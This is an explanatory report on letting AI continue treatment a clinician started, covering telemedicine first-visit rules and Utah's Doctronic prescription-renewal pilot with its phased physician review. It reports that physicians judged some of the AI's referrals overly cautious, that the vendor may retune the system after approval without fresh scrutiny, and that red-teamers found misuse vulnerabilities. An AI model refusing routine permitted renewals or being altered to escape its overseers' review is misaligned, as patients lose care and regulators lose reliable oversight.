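Suppose that changes serious enough to overturn the doctor's decision arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Let P(t) be the probability that the decision still holds after *t* years. In a very short time dt, the chance of a change is r dt, so P falls by rP dt. This gives dP/dt = −rP. If the decision was right at the start, then P(0) = 1 and the solution is:

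P(t) = exp(−rt)

A rate of 0.1 means one such change every ten years on average, which might describe a stable patient on a familiar drug. A rate of 1 means one change a year. After six months, the probability that the decision still holds is 95% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one.

By the same formula, a human must reassess the case within −ln(p)/r years to keep the probability above a chosen level *p*. At 95%, that is about six months for the stable patient and 19 days for the changeable one.

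| Changes per year (r) | Decision holds after six months | Decision holds after 270 days | Time until 95% | Time until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 187 days | 37 days |
| 0.5 | 78% | 69% | 37 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 61% | 48% | 19 days | 4 days |

After 270 days, or three 90-day renewals, the doctor's decision would probably still be right for the stable patient but slightly more likely to be wrong than right for the changeable patient.

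A stage-based rule therefore needs an expiry date for the human's decision, and the date has to suit the case. South Korea's remote care pilot did this roughly at first, with limits of 30 days for most illnesses and a year for listed chronic diseases. If *r* were 1 for most illnesses and 0.1 for the chronic ones, the decision would have a 92% chance of still holding at the 30-day limit and a 90% chance at the one-year limit, so the two limits would be about equally strict. The later six-month limit for all illnesses is simpler but doesn't adjust for the type of illness. Utah's office has proposed checkpoints that vary by drug.

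The model leaves out changes that the AI can detect. If the AI detects a fraction *d* of them and refers those patients to a doctor, undetected changes occur at the lower rate r(1 − d). An AI that detected 80% of changes would extend the changeable patient's 19 days to about 94. But for changes that the patient cannot feel, the original, shorter interval is safer unless the AI can see recent test results.

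The model also treats all changes as equally harmful, although an outdated prescription for a blood thinner can kill and one for a mild allergy tablet may only be a nuisance. A regulator could require a higher probability for the more dangerous drug. Raising it from 95% to 99% would shorten the stable patient's interval from about six months to 37 days. But more frequent checks can do harm if patients run out of tablets while they wait for an appointment. Utah's office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

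Two of the model's assumptions also make the original decision look more reliable than it would in practice. The rate of change may be higher just after a patient starts a drug, when side effects often appear, which would be a reason to do the first check early. The first decision may also have been wrong. If only 90% of first decisions were right, every probability in the table would fall by a tenth, and whoever reassessed the patient would have to question the original diagnosis as well as look for changes since.

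For a software agent, counting actions may make more sense than counting days. Suppose one message in a thousand created a situation that the research head's instructions did not fit. The chance that her instructions had fitted every message would fall to 95% after about 50 messages, which an agent handling dozens an hour would reach in an hour or two. Baum and colleagues suggest reviewing an agent's work during a session, at the end of each working period, and over longer stretches in which patterns such as the neglected students become visible. They also suggest that the person revise the instructions whenever his or her role or project changes, even if the last review was recent.

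## What has telemedicine learned from requiring a first visit in person?

Telemedicine has the longest record of using a first-contact rule. *Policies and Practices of Cross-border Teleconsultation in Japan* traces Japan's version to a 1997 directive, which allowed remote consultations for stable patients already under care and excluded first visits. Before March 2020, 11 of 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, limited telemedicine to patients who had already seen a doctor in person. After the pandemic began, only six did, according to Lyu and colleagues.

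These changes let researchers compare care with and without a first in-person visit. But a human clinician handled the case at every stage, so the evidence is about the first-visit rule, not about AI.

### Who counts as a returning patient?

China's national rules require an earlier diagnosis for online care, but each hospital decides how to check for one. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 36 Beijing institutions that provided 968,786 online visits in 2023, or 89.5% of the city's total. At 26 of them, software checked whether a patient qualified before a doctor accepted the request, while doctors did the whole check at the other ten.

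The 29 nonprofit hospitals in the survey mostly checked where and when the earlier visit took place. Twenty-two accepted any earlier visit to the same hospital, three required the same department, and one required the same doctor. Eleven set a limit of six months, nine allowed a year, and two, both children's hospitals, allowed three years. Seven set no time limit. Of place, timing and diagnosis, the national rules insist only on diagnosis, yet 21 hospitals set no condition on it. Seven required the same diagnosis and one a related diagnosis.

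At most of these hospitals, a woman with high blood pressure could pass the first check because of a recent visit about a sprained ankle. Software can easily check the date of a visit and the hospital's name, but judging whether two diagnoses match takes medical knowledge, so hospitals left that to the doctor during the consultation. Doctors ended less than 2% of online visits by turning the patient away, for example when someone's blood pressure had risen too high for a simple refill. Either the first check worked well or doctors seldom looked for a reason to refuse, and we can't tell which from a survey of hospital managers.

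The same-hospital condition goes further than national policy, and hospitals adopted it partly for non-medical reasons. Of the 26 that accepted only their own patients, 19 said they distrusted other institutions' results, 18 feared disputes involving another hospital, and 10 could not see outside records. A patient with a sound diagnosis from another hospital would have to repeat the first visit at one of these 26.

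The seven for-profit institutions had looser rules, and five set no conditions on place, diagnosis or timing. Supervision revealed that one for-profit institution, which specialised in psychological services, was treating new patients online despite the national ban. It provided 134,715 visits in 2023, about 14% of visits in the survey. Lyu and colleagues report no significant harm to quality or safety there, but nobody compared its patients with similar people who had started in person. The survey left out institutions with few visits or poor compliance scores, so practice at the city's other institutions is probably looser still.

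### What doctors do with the first visit

At a hospital in Guangzhou, doctors use the first visit partly to decide who is suitable for remote care. Wang and colleagues examined 39,239 online follow-up visits there in 2021 and interviewed 12 staff, seven of them physicians. A cardiologist described examining patients in person first, then moving those who are stable and live far away to online care. A specialist in infectious diseases asks hepatitis B patients to come back in person every three months. A kidney specialist keeps patients with IgA nephropathy, an inflammatory kidney disease, off the service because they need weekly checks. The national rules include no such checkpoints, and these doctors set their own for each disease.

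The cardiologist also admitted sometimes giving in to first-time patients who pressed for a prescription online, and choosing milder drugs for them. In those cases the doctor switched from a stage-based rule to a task-based one, limiting which drugs to prescribe instead of insisting on a first visit. The travel time saved helps explain why patients pressed. Wang and colleagues estimated the one-way journey by public transport at 1.1 hours for patients in Guangzhou and 9.4 hours for those from other provinces. Their interviews describe how doctors try to keep follow-up safe, but they did not measure patients' health, so they could not tell whether those efforts work.

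*Tele-Follow-Up and Outpatient Care* offers better evidence on what happens when a hospital opens remote care only to returning patients. A large Chinese hospital introduced video follow-up in neurology in August 2018 and in primary care in March 2019. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, measuring how patient numbers changed in those two departments and subtracting the change over the same period in 22 departments without the service. This removes any trend common to the whole hospital.

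The researchers first estimated that follow-up visits rose by 54%, then put the rise at 48% in their final analysis. In-person follow-ups rose by 14% and in-person first visits by 8%. Most of the extra first visits came from rural patients with several illnesses. The researchers think people who had dreaded a series of long journeys became more willing to make the first one. Hospital readmissions also fell.

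A first-visit requirement may therefore keep fewer people away if everything after the visit is easy. But the hospital had chosen two departments that suited remote care, and its patients were mostly children. Every patient also had to start in person, so the study cannot show what would happen without that requirement.

### Abortion by post in Britain

Until March 2020, a woman in Britain who wanted an early medical abortion had to visit a clinic for an ultrasound scan and take the first of two drugs there. Emergency orders then let her receive both drugs by post and take them at home after a telephone or video consultation. *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no‐test medical abortion* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compared patients of the three main providers before and after the change. Its data cover 85% of medical abortions in England and Wales over the period.

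| | 1 January to 1 March 2020: all in person | 6 April to 30 June 2020: remote where suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions | 22,158 | 29,984 |
| Average wait for treatment | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
| Successful without surgery | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Haemorrhages requiring transfusion | 8 | 7 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found before treatment | 37 | 39 |
| Ectopic pregnancies found after treatment | 2 | 10 |

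Only 61% of the second group had a fully remote abortion. To qualify, a woman had to have a low risk of ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause dangerous bleeding, and be less than ten weeks pregnant, judging by her last period. Everyone else came in for a scan. Within the second group, remote abortions succeeded more often than in-person ones, 99.2% against 98.1%, but the clinics saw the less straightforward cases in person. The comparison in the table is fairer because it includes all patients. It tests remote care combined with careful screening, not the abolition of in-person visits.

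The last row covers ectopic pregnancies, which the scans had been catching. Clinicians found 2 of 39 after treatment under the old system and 10 of 49 under the new one. As a share of all patients, late discoveries rose from 0.01% to 0.03%, a difference that could easily be chance. Aiken and colleagues argue that the abortion drugs do not affect an ectopic pregnancy, so the priority is to find it before it does harm, and shorter waits may help clinicians do so. Their argument is plausible, but ten cases are too few to establish it.

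The providers did not follow up every patient, so the data may omit complications treated elsewhere, although regulators knew of no additional cases. Three of the five researchers also worked for the providers. A smaller Scottish study, *Telemedicine medical abortion at home under 12 weeks' gestation* (Reynolds-Wright, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021), partly makes up for the missing data by following 663 women and checking hospital records. According to Aiken and colleagues, 98% of those abortions succeeded, and no woman needed a transfusion or went into hospital with an infection.

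A randomised trial in Edinburgh could have removed the doubts about selection, but the pandemic stopped it with only 125 of a planned 1,222 participants enrolled. Reynolds-Wright, Norrie and Cameron (2023), in *Using telemedicine to improve early medical abortion at home (UTAH)*, compared telephone with in-person consultations. Both groups still came in for a scan, so the trial tested only whether the conversation could take place by telephone. Twelve of the 63 women in the telephone group had unscheduled contact with the service afterwards, compared with three of 62 in the in-person group. The researchers suggest that women who had already spoken to the clinic by telephone may have felt more comfortable calling again. If so, some of the extra contact was a benefit, but the trial was too small to tell.

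### Opioid treatment in the United States

When the United States waived the in-person examination, doctors could start patients on buprenorphine remotely. *Telemedicine Buprenorphine Initiation and Retention in Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Hammerslag, Mack and colleagues, 2023) studied people in Kentucky and Ohio insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The share of patients who started remotely rose from about 2% in early 2020 to about 16% that spring.

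Among people who began treatment between April and September, the odds of staying on it for 90 days were 13% higher after a remote start in Kentucky and 19% higher in Ohio. This mattered because only 45% of patients in Kentucky and 28.5% in Ohio stayed on treatment that long. The researchers found no clear difference in nonfatal overdoses, but the uncertainty for Kentucky ranged from 44% lower odds to 40% higher. They did not count overdose deaths.

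The two groups differed from the start. People with a recent overdose had 33% lower odds of starting remotely in Kentucky and 26% lower in Ohio, and Black patients were also less likely to do so. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not account for anything a doctor noticed and didn't record. Some doctors may have had the patients who worried them most start in person.

Patients who started remotely may also have already met the clinician in person. Hammerslag and colleagues counted a start as remote if the patient had a telemedicine visit in the week before the first prescription, regardless of any earlier visits. *Tele-Buprenorphine Initiations for Opioid Use Disorder Without In-Person Relationships* reports on 22,601 remote starts between March 2020 and November 2022. In 72% of them, the patient had seen the same clinician in person within the previous two years, and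 in another 8%, the two met in person within 30 days afterwards. The remaining one in five had neither kind of visit.

Most of this evidence therefore concerns known patients starting a new treatment, or patients who were examined slightly later. It supports letting a doctor begin buprenorphine before the examination, but there is much less evidence for skipping the examination altogether. The evidence from American military veterans is weaker still. In *Use of and Retention on Video, Telephone, and In-Person Buprenorphine Treatment*, veterans with any remote visit were more likely to stay in treatment than those with only in-person visits, but people who stay longer have more visits and so more chances to have a remote one.

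### More hospital admissions in Japan

The clearest warning comes from Japan, where doctors could see new patients remotely from April 2020. *Hospitalization after Initial Telemedicine Versus in-Person Consultation for Outpatients* (Morita, Sasabuchi and Yasunaga, 2025) used insurance claims to study first consultations for acute respiratory or digestive illness. It matched 5,527 patients seen remotely with 22,108 seen in person, based on age, sex, date, diagnosis, other illnesses, recent medicines and earlier hospital stays.

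Within a month, 1.0% of the remote patients were admitted to hospital, compared with 0.5% of the others, or about one extra admission for every 205 remote consultations. The researchers found no difference among children under 15. The figures were 1.1% and 0.5% among people aged 16 to 64, and 2.3% and 1.4% among older people. Deaths were too rare to compare.

Morita and colleagues suggest that the remote doctors lacked information, since they could not listen to a chest, press on an abdomen or run a basic test. Alternatively, sicker people may have chosen to telephone, or clinics may have told people with a fever to stay away. Insurance claims do not record how ill someone felt. The result held when the researchers left out everyone admitted within the first week, which makes it less likely that the remote patients just urgently needed a hospital when they called. But the study also excluded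 patients who had further examinations after the first consultation, which may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The doubled rate is a reason for caution with adults who have acute symptoms, but it does not prove that remote doctors missed disease.

### Companies that hurried the first assessment

The American waiver also allowed companies to prescribe with little assessment of patients. In June 2024 federal prosecutors charged the founder and the clinical president of Done Global, an online company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to the Department of Justice, Done arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills, kept first appointments under 30 minutes and pressed its clinicians to prescribe to people who did not qualify. A jury in San Francisco convicted both executives in November 2025. Another company, Cerebral, agreed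 in November 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million over practices that had encouraged improper stimulant prescriptions.

An in-person requirement would have made Done's business much harder to run, since a company cannot easily examine patients all over the country in a few months. But a rule that only required a human to go first would not have stopped it, because human clinicians saw Done's patients first and wrote the prescriptions. Prosecutors also said that Done refused to pay clinicians for follow-up visits and offered an automatic refill feature that generated a request every month. One hurried human decision could then lead to a long series of stimulant prescriptions with hardly anyone checking on the patient again. A regulator who lets an AI continue a doctor's treatment would need to know how the doctor reached the first decision, and whether anybody had a financial reason to rush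 it.

### When the first visit is worth requiring

A first visit adds the most safety when the decision depends on something that only an examination or test can reveal, and when a mistake could do serious harm before anyone notices, as with an adult who has new abdominal pain. It adds less when a patient's answers can provide most of the information needed and the service sees in person everyone whose answers raise doubt, as British abortion providers did. Requiring a visit can do more harm than good when waiting is dangerous. Someone ready to start buprenorphine today may not be ready in three weeks, and a later abortion carries more risk than an early one.

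Many cases fall between these. A new patient with high blood pressure can take readings at home with a cheap cuff, but nobody can check kidney function by video. Before prescribing lisinopril, the doctor needs a recent blood test, which a local laboratory could do without a doctor present. A rule requiring the test would protect this patient better than one requiring a visit, because a patient can complete a visit without having the test. This can easily happen when any recent appointment counts, as it did at the Beijing hospitals.

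Dropping the requirement does not guarantee better access either. In *Telemedicine Uptake During and After Pandemic-Era Deregulation in Japan*, Ohashi, Abe and colleagues (2026) counted 77 million outpatient visits in Hokkaido between April 2022 and December 2024, when Japan allowed remote first visits. Only 0.6% were remote. Doctors earned less for remote visits than for in-person ones and had to pay for the equipment, and many patients preferred to meet face to face. In Britain, where clinics reorganised around remote care, most early medical abortions at the three main providers were remote within three months.

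## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions but not start them?

The telemedicine studies compare doctors with other doctors. Utah's pilot with Doctronic is the closest thing to a real trial of an AI that continues treatment a clinician started. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the public launch followed in January.

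### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in Utah is running out of lisinopril. On Doctronic's website, she confirms that she is in the state, enters the drug and chooses a local pharmacy. She then uploads her ID and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The agreement requires the identity check partly to stop people from getting extra refills through several accounts. Doctronic must also tell her how it will use her data and where she can complain to the state.

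Next, the AI checks her Surescripts record and the photograph of her pill bottle. If it cannot read the label or match the name to her ID, the request ends and she gets an email address for technical support.

The AI then asks her to confirm the dose, how often she takes the drug, what condition it treats, and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses, and any other medicines or supplements. She might mention a potassium supplement, which can be dangerous with lisinopril. The AI also asks about laboratory tests, but the procedure in the agreement doesn't include retrieving the results.

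If the patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a physician. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can raise doubts with a Doctronic physician. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company, said in Fortune (2026) the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. The state later removed two of them: butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

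### 250 patients, or 250 renewals in each group?

Accounts of the pilot differ on how many cases doctors must review before the AI can send renewals without prior approval. Stanford Law School counts the first 250 patients overall, while Fortune reported 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Schedule B of the agreement signed by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supports Stanford's count, because it refers to the first 250 patients who go through the system and does not divide them by medicine.

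The state then changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office gives no date for the change, but Fortune reported the new count on 8 January 2026.

This change matters most for the riskier drugs. One of the list's nine groups contains more than 40 drugs for the heart, blood pressure and cholesterol, while another contains only five drugs that prevent blood clots, including apixaban. Under the original count, the AI could have renewed apixaban without prior review once doctors had reviewed renewals of statins and blood-pressure tablets for 250 patients, even if they had never reviewed an apixaban renewal. Now the five anti-clotting drugs need 250 reviewed renewals of their own.

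| Phase | Cases covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 prescriptions in each group; originally the first 250 patients overall | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| Three | All later cases | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes doctors reviewing a 10% sample of decisions in phase two, but Schedule B requires them to review every decision in that phase. This matters because phase two is the first time the AI's mistakes could reach patients, and a 10% sample would miss most of the mistakes that doctors would find afterwards under full review.

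Schedule B also doesn't specify how often physicians must agree with the AI before review becomes lighter, though it requires Doctronic to report how often they do. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, does set a threshold. According to a summary by the Utah Office of AI Policy, it is more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

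### The results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. A physician reviewed each recommended renewal and agreed with 91%. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a test result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

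A second physician reviewed those doubtful cases and usually thought the AI had gathered enough information. Counting every renewal that either physician found appropriate raises the agreement rate to 97%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
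| Renew | First physician wanted more information; second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed with the AI | 2 |
| Refer | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Refer | Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 cases out of 100, and most of the other 15 were referrals the physician thought unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes up the patient's time but is much less dangerous than an unsuitable renewal.

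The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favors the AI. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Some of the renewals that the first physician approved might also have failed a second review.

The second physician questioned about a third of the cases that the first had questioned. If their doubts had been unrelated, that share would have been about 9%. The overlap suggests that some of those renewals had a real problem and that the doubts were not all a matter of personal preference.

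*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be reassuring if two physicians had independently judged the same ordinary requests. If the rate of agreement between physicians came from the second opinions, the comparison would be unfair to the physicians, because those opinions covered only cases that somebody had already found difficult.

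All the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare also warned that the sample was small.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained records with later figures from the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the figures. Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 renewals, physicians flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

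These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, since 72% of 2,317 would be about 1,670 renewals. The 72% may leave out requests that ended before the AI reached a decision, such as those where the patient failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. The AI may also have become more cautious, or patients may have given up partway. Whatever the reason, the AI did not complete a renewal for three in four people who asked for one.

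The rate of flagged renewals is also uncertain, because Nonalgorithmic does not give the number that physicians reviewed. The 13 flagged renewals would be at least 2.2% of the total if physicians reviewed only completed renewals, and 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The higher rate is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician endorsed in the first five months. A renewal flagged for safety would not necessarily have hurt anyone, since the result of a missing blood test may turn out to be normal.

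The figures also help show which phase the pilot has reached. In July, the Associated Press reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare still placed it in phase one. Doctronic needs 250 filled prescriptions in each of nine groups, or 2,250 in total, to bring them all through that phase. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If only those count, at most two groups could have reached 250, and each would still have needed the state's approval.

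The original term ended in October 2026. The state can extend such a pilot, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November.

### Why agreement under review doesn't show that the AI is safe alone

Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in phase one a physician has to approve every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If that worked as intended, the 13 flagged renewals did no harm because a physician stopped them, whereas an AI working alone would have sent them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 2.2%, every 10,000 unreviewed renewals would include about 220 that two doctors would have questioned on safety grounds.

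The agreement rate may also include cases where the physician and the AI made the same mistake, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the woman on lisinopril misunderstood her last kidney test and says it was fine. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician reads the same answer and agrees, and the pilot records a success. More reviews of this kind would not reveal the mistake unless somebody checked her actual result.

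Automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further, because the physicians were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made. They asked for more information in 9% of cases, so they did not simply approve everything, but that figure doesn't show how many problems they missed.

The system that earns a good record in phase one may also differ from the one that later works alone. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines after physicians found it overly cautious. This would help patients whom the AI refers unnecessarily, but the AI could then approve some requests that it now refers for good reason. The state's office said it was not rushing to make the system less cautious. As TechTarget reported, Michelle Mello, who studies health policy at Stanford, warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after a state accepts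 it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

There is also little information about what happened to patients afterwards. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm from a renewal if the company becomes aware of it, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer may never tell the company that renewed her blood thinner. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Its evidence was anecdotal, such as praise for the service's languages and its availability at night.

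The same status report rated the cases where physicians had disagreed with the AI as no, minor, or minor-to-moderate risk. It also noted that outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail, had found potential vulnerabilities to misuse. However, the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

In a better test, independent physicians would see the patient's full health record and make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Researchers would also follow patients for months and compare them with people whose own clinics renewed their prescriptions. Without that comparison group, nobody can tell whether two doctors would also flag 2% of ordinary refills.

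Phase one is a weak test of whether a human only needs to go first for another reason: a second clinician still approves each renewal. The results show how well the AI prepares a decision for a doctor. The test of the stage-based rule begins only in phase two, when the AI can act on the original prescription without anyone approving the renewal beforehand.

### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each refill needs a new assessment and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They wanted professionals with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before launch.

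The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported every month, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It also argued that the board should make such recommendations only through public meetings, rather than by letter.

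The reply is convincing about phase one, because a patient whose renewal needs a doctor's approval is in much the same position as one whose clinic handles refill requests from a queue. But the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when patients could get renewals without a doctor assessing them first, and full review in April cannot justify dropping it later.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals in the later phases without independently validated evidence that such renewals are safe, effective and equitable. This condition would allow phase one to continue. A critic interviewed for KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) went further and favoured suspending and redesigning the pilot, partly so that it would produce useful long-term information. Doctronic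 told the board that it was following the process as designed.

The state has since met some of these demands. Mello had complained in March that the state planned no independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state later began one, but Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the evaluation relied on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. The licensing board now has a working group that regularly discusses pilots with the state's AI office, and outside evaluators will examine new proposals.

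A later critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal and colleagues, August 2026), pointed out that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. If the system cannot see them, its rules cannot use them to escalate a case, a point the paper makes in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine (for an underactive thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure), require blood tests for safe use. If too much levothyroxine makes a patient restless, she may blame stress, and an AI that relies on her account could reasonably renew the same dose.

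### The memorandum of May 2026

The state had considered the missing data before Jaiswal and colleagues published. On 6 May, about two weeks after rejecting the board's request, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' electronic health records.

Unlike Surescripts' dispensing data, a full health record may contain kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. A hospital might have told a patient to stop a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. A doctor might have diagnosed bipolar disorder in a patient who takes an antidepressant, a combination that calls for caution. Patients might not mention either fact to a chatbot.

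The office considered three options:

- **Option A** would require a health record. Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment. Patients could decline both and still use the service, but Doctronic would have to record their reasons.
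- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B. It reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot might help most. Many ordinary refills also go through without anyone studying the full record, so Option A would hold the AI to a higher standard than some clinics meet. Recording patients' reasons for declining would at least identify obstacles such as privacy concerns or the lack of a previous provider.

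These reasons support keeping the service open to people without records, but Option A would also have done this for anyone willing to attend one free appointment. The main difference is that Option B also lets the AI renew prescriptions for patients who decline both the record and the appointment, even though it has the least information about them.

The office also argued that Option A would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This part of its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the list itself, which includes levothyroxine. It also conflicts with the end of the same memorandum, where the office proposed laboratory tests for several drugs that remained on the list:

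| Drugs | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions before every refill about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers, and recent or planned procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. First fill limited to 30 days, physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year. Current laboratory results on file before release |
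| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and salts such as potassium |

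The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which the state did. Slides for the licensing board list changes to the pilot, including better health-record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs. The slides do not give the intervals, so the checkpoints may not have taken effect exactly as the office proposed.

These checkpoints would be an improvement. They would give the original prescription an expiry date that depends on the drug, as the simple expiry model suggests. They would also require a test result where one matters and keep the AI from extending a short steroid course that a doctor meant to end.

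However, the safeguards do not cover similar drugs consistently. Ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding, is on the list but not among the drugs named in the memorandum as needing extra questions. The chlorthalidone safeguards do not mention hydrochlorothiazide or furosemide, diuretics that can also disturb a patient's potassium. Writing a rule for each class of drug would make such omissions less likely.

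### Who answers for a bad renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues contrast an ordinary renewal, for which one clinician is responsible, with an automated one, which involves five parties: the company that built the AI, a contracted physician who checked previous requests, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. Each could plausibly say that another was responsible.

The state says every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, companies in these pilots must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

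But the agreement weakens the protection the physician's name appears to offer. In Schedule A, Utah's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic provider simply for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. The promise applies only if the provider does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. It also covers only state enforcement, so patients keep whatever legal remedies they already had, including the right to sue Doctronic.

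Doctronic's terms of service could make such a lawsuit difficult. The memorandum of 6 May objected to one clause stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice and another denying that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to exceed $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for AI renewals, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lifting the limit on damages.

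The state's slides list updated terms among the changes to the pilot. But Jaiswal and colleagues reported at the end of August that the terms still denied a physician–patient relationship, limited damages and required individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. The update may have come after they examined the terms, or may have left those clauses in place.

A patient would also need evidence. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to create a medical record, keep it and make it available to the patient. Schedule B requires the company to log every decision the AI makes but does not give patients a right to see the log. If the woman on lisinopril told the AI about her potassium supplement and it renewed her tablets anyway, the company would hold the best proof of what she said.

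## Is AI safer in follow-up care than at first contact?

A stage-based rule assumes that an AI will do less harm by continuing a patient's treatment than by starting it. Telemedicine research gives some support for this. *Telemedicine as a substitute for in-person primary care* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reviewed 149 studies and found the clearest support for remote care in stable follow-up, routine monitoring and prescription renewal. Remote first diagnoses were much harder to defend. But those studies mostly concern human doctors, and an AI may make mistakes that a doctor would not.

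Researchers have tested AI at both stages, but on very different tasks. In follow-up, the AI has mostly applied fixed rules to a treatment a clinician had already chosen. At first contact, it has questioned patients and suggested diagnoses, while a doctor made the final decision.

### Adjusting insulin at home

Many people with type 2 diabetes need a daily dose of long-acting insulin. Clinicians adjust the dose in small steps until the patient's morning blood sugar reaches a target, usually at visits three to six months apart, so patients can spend a long time on the wrong dose. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested a faster method on 32 adults at four Stanford clinics in 2021 and 2022.

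Half the patients, chosen at random, received a smart speaker with the researchers' software. Before the software could start, the patient's clinician set a starting dose, a target range and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reported blood sugar and insulin use to the speaker each day, and the software worked out the next dose. Clinicians adjusted insulin as usual for the other half, whose speakers only reminded them to fill in a log.

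| After eight weeks | Voice AI (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the blood sugar target | 13 | 4 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
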